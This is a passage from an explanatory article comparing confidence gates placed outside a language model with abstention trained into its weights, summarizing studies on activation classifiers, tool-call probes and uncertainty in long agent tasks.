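| +1, −1, +0.4 | 70% | about 69% | 41.8% |
| +100, −1, +0.4 | 1.4% | about 75% | 44.5% |
| +1, −100, +0.4 | 99.4% | about 69% | 42.5% |
| +1, −1, +40 | never answer | about 43% | 28.5% |

Multiplying the penalty for a mistake by a hundred had almost no effect, as RiskEval also found. A large reward for abstaining had more effect, but GPT-5 mini still answered about 43% of questions when abstaining was worth forty times as much as a right answer. A user could try several payoffs and keep the one that gives acceptable results, but can't tell from the numbers in the prompt how strict the model will be.

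### A trained score that releases or holds an answer

An outside gate can use information from inside the model without changing the weights. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) propose such a gate for AI agents in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*. The agent acts on an answer if the answer's score reaches a threshold. Otherwise, a person reviews the answer first.

They had Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, answer about 88,000 training questions, and graded the answers automatically. They trained a linear classifier with 2,305 parameters to predict whether each answer was right. Its input is Gemma's final-layer activations after the last token of the answer, which can reflect the question, any accompanying text and the answer. For closed models, whose activations are unavailable, they trained other classifiers on the text alone.

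The next table shows how many answers could be released using each score if 95% of the released answers had to be correct. The researchers did not train the classifiers on the six new datasets, but they did choose new thresholds for those datasets.

| Score | AUROC, original datasets | Released, original datasets | Released, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on activations | 0.88 | 62.1% | 20.7% |
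| Best classifier on text | 0.80 | 22.7% | 0.3% |
| Token probability | 0.80 | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0% | 0% |

AUROC understates the differences between the scores, because a strict accuracy target depends on the answers at the top of the ranking, where the weaker scores have too many errors. Stated confidence was better calibrated than the classifier on activations, with an average calibration gap of 7 percentage points versus 22. But stated confidence took only eight different values, most of them close to the model's average accuracy, so no threshold could pick out a reliable group of answers. Simple rescaling cut the classifier's gap to less than 1 point without changing its ranking.

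The experiments don't test an agent's actions. More than 98% of the original test questions came from SQuAD, where the answer appears in a passage supplied with the question. On the 164 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, the classifier's AUROC was 0.62. Alves and Vermeersch also chose each threshold on the same cases they used to evaluate it. A check on held-out parts of the original data gave almost the same coverage for the classifier on activations, but their method has no guarantee like the binomial bound. A score trained on reading comprehension would need new tests before anyone used it to decide whether an agent should send a payment.

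### A probe that decides on tool calls

A gate can also act before the model answers. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a gate that decides whether a model should use a tool, such as a calculator or a search engine. They had each model try 900 training tasks without tools and recorded which ones it failed. They then trained a linear probe to predict these failures from all layers' activations at the end of the prompt.

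When the probe predicts success, the system starts the model's reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." When the probe predicts failure, the reply starts with a sentence saying the model needs a tool. Saxena and Upadhyay showed that inserted sentences like these can change a model's decision even when they carry no information. Here the sentence is based on the probe's estimate, so following it can help the model.

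On 2,250 test tasks, Qwen3-4B-Instruct normally made 0.94 tool calls per task and got 89.2% right. The researchers then compared the probe with other scores that used the same inserted sentences. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was:

| Score that chooses the sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 90.4% |
| Probability of answering "No" when asked if it can solve the task without tools | 87.1% |
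| Probability that the reply begins with a tool call | 85.6% |

Many stated confidence values were tied, so no cut-off gave close to 0.76 calls per task. Three cut-offs each gave 1.03 calls, and the next gave 0.52 calls with 82.4% accuracy. The probe reached 84.8% accuracy with 0.46 calls.

The probe therefore distinguishes between tasks more finely than the model's stated confidence does. It is also trained more directly, on the model's recorded failures, while stated confidence depends on how the model was trained to describe itself. The difference was greatest in Llama 3.1 8B. When the prompt told this model to reason about whether it needed a tool, accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, because the model repeatedly wrote that it would call a tool without calling it. The probe still predicted from the model's activations which tasks needed a tool, with an AUROC of 0.93.

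The hard tasks include trillion-scale arithmetic and questions about invented people, so a probe could do well by recognizing large numbers and unfamiliar names. The result therefore doesn't establish the title's claim that the models "know" when they need tools. Sun and colleagues partly tested whether such cues were enough by training another probe only to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. It reached 82.2% accuracy at 0.47 calls, close to the original probe's 84.8% at 0.46. The recorded failures seem to help, but much of the benefit may come from visible signs of difficulty.

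The inserted sentence also doesn't bind the model. Llama 3.1 8B often did not follow it, and at the middle threshold its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 69.7%. A stricter version forces the reply to begin as either a direct answer or a tool call, which puts the decision fully outside the model.

Sun and colleagues also tried to train this gate into the model's weights. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on examples that gave direct answers for the tasks it could solve and tool calls for the others. Accuracy rose slightly, but the model still made between 0.94 and 1.00 calls per task, even with 6,000 examples. The probe, trained on 900 examples, cut calls to 0.58 per task with 88.5% accuracy. However, imitating examples is a weak way to teach a model to avoid unnecessary calls, because nothing in the training penalizes them.

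### Scores that arrive too late in long tasks

An agent may search the web for dozens of steps before it answers, and a gate could save time and money by stopping a failing attempt early. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether uncertainty could be used to do this. Five open models answered hard research questions with up to 80 tool calls each, and stated their confidence at every step.

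After the last step, stated confidence separated successful attempts from failed ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. This is much better than in the multiple-choice studies, possibly because an agent that has searched for evidence can tell whether it found any. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities exceeded 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Combining five signals in one classifier didn't help.

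The researchers attribute this to path switching, where an agent drops one line of search and starts another. In one example, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches as it tried different combinations of clues. The next step led to the right man, and confidence rose to 95%. A gate that stopped the agent when its confidence fell below 60% would have ended the attempt before that step.

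On BrowseComp, a set of questions about information that is hard to find online, 87% of attempts included at least one detected switch. The correlation between confidence and success was below 0.15 before an agent's last switch and rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 within five steps after it. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because an agent also has more evidence later. A gate also couldn't use the pattern directly, because nobody knows during a task which switch will be the last.

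Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and using its final confidence to decide whether to start again, which they report worked better than intervening along the way. This suits a research question, where a failed attempt wastes only time and money, but not an agent that might delete a file at step 12. That agent needs a gate that checks whether the particular action is right, rather than whether the whole task will succeed. Li and colleagues tested neither such a gate nor probes on activations, which might detect trouble earlier than stated confidence does.

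### How the two placements compare

The clearest difference is how easily a user can adjust the gate. A user can set an outside threshold to any value, while TruthRL's coverage stayed almost the same even after retraining with different rewards. Users can also add an outside threshold to a model that already abstains, but this can only make the system stricter, because the model has given no answer to the questions it declined.

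The same missing answers make a trained gate harder to audit. An outside gate can log the answer, the score and the threshold for every case, so an auditor can work out what a different threshold would have released. An auditor can't tell from a log of "I don't know" replies which ones were necessary. They would have to make the model guess, as *I-CALM* did, and a forced guess may differ from the answer the model would have given freely. An outside gate's decisions are still easier to check than to explain. For example, an auditor can't tell from the 2,305 parameters of a linear classifier why one answer scored 0.52 and another 0.54.

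Both kinds of gate can become less reliable when the data or the reply format changes. With the threshold kept at 0.5, 95% of the answers that Alves and Vermeersch's classifier released were right on the original datasets, but only 88% were right on the new ones. The trained gate that learned from 540 invented cases worked on new subjects but became unreliable when the reply format left no room for reasoning. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested each model on the same set of questions, so their comparison can't show which placement handles change better. The outside gate is at least easier to repair. Fitting the linear classifier took less than two minutes once the activations and graded answers were available, whereas a trained gate needs another round of fine-tuning.

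Both kinds of gate withhold answers that would have been right. TruthRL's starting model had correctly answered about 16% of the questions that TruthRL declined. In *I-CALM*, GPT-5 mini's forced guesses were right on about 20% of the questions it declined. Of the answers that the classifier on activations held for review at the 95% target, 57% were right. This higher share doesn't make it the worst gate, because its model was right on 81% of all questions, and under a strict target any imperfect score holds back many correct answers. An outside gate makes this loss of correct answers visible, and the user can reduce it by accepting more errors.

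A gate outside the model relies on an explicit score, and in Alves and Vermeersch's tests, stated confidence was so uninformative that a gate using it could release no answers. A gate trained into the weights has no visible score but needs the same kind of information. Suppose a model is right on 40% of questions and nothing in its activations distinguishes these from the rest. If it gets +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, the best it can learn is to decline every question, or to answer every question if it is right on 60%. Rewards can teach a model to use what it can detect about its own errors, but when it can detect nothing, only better answers or new information will help.
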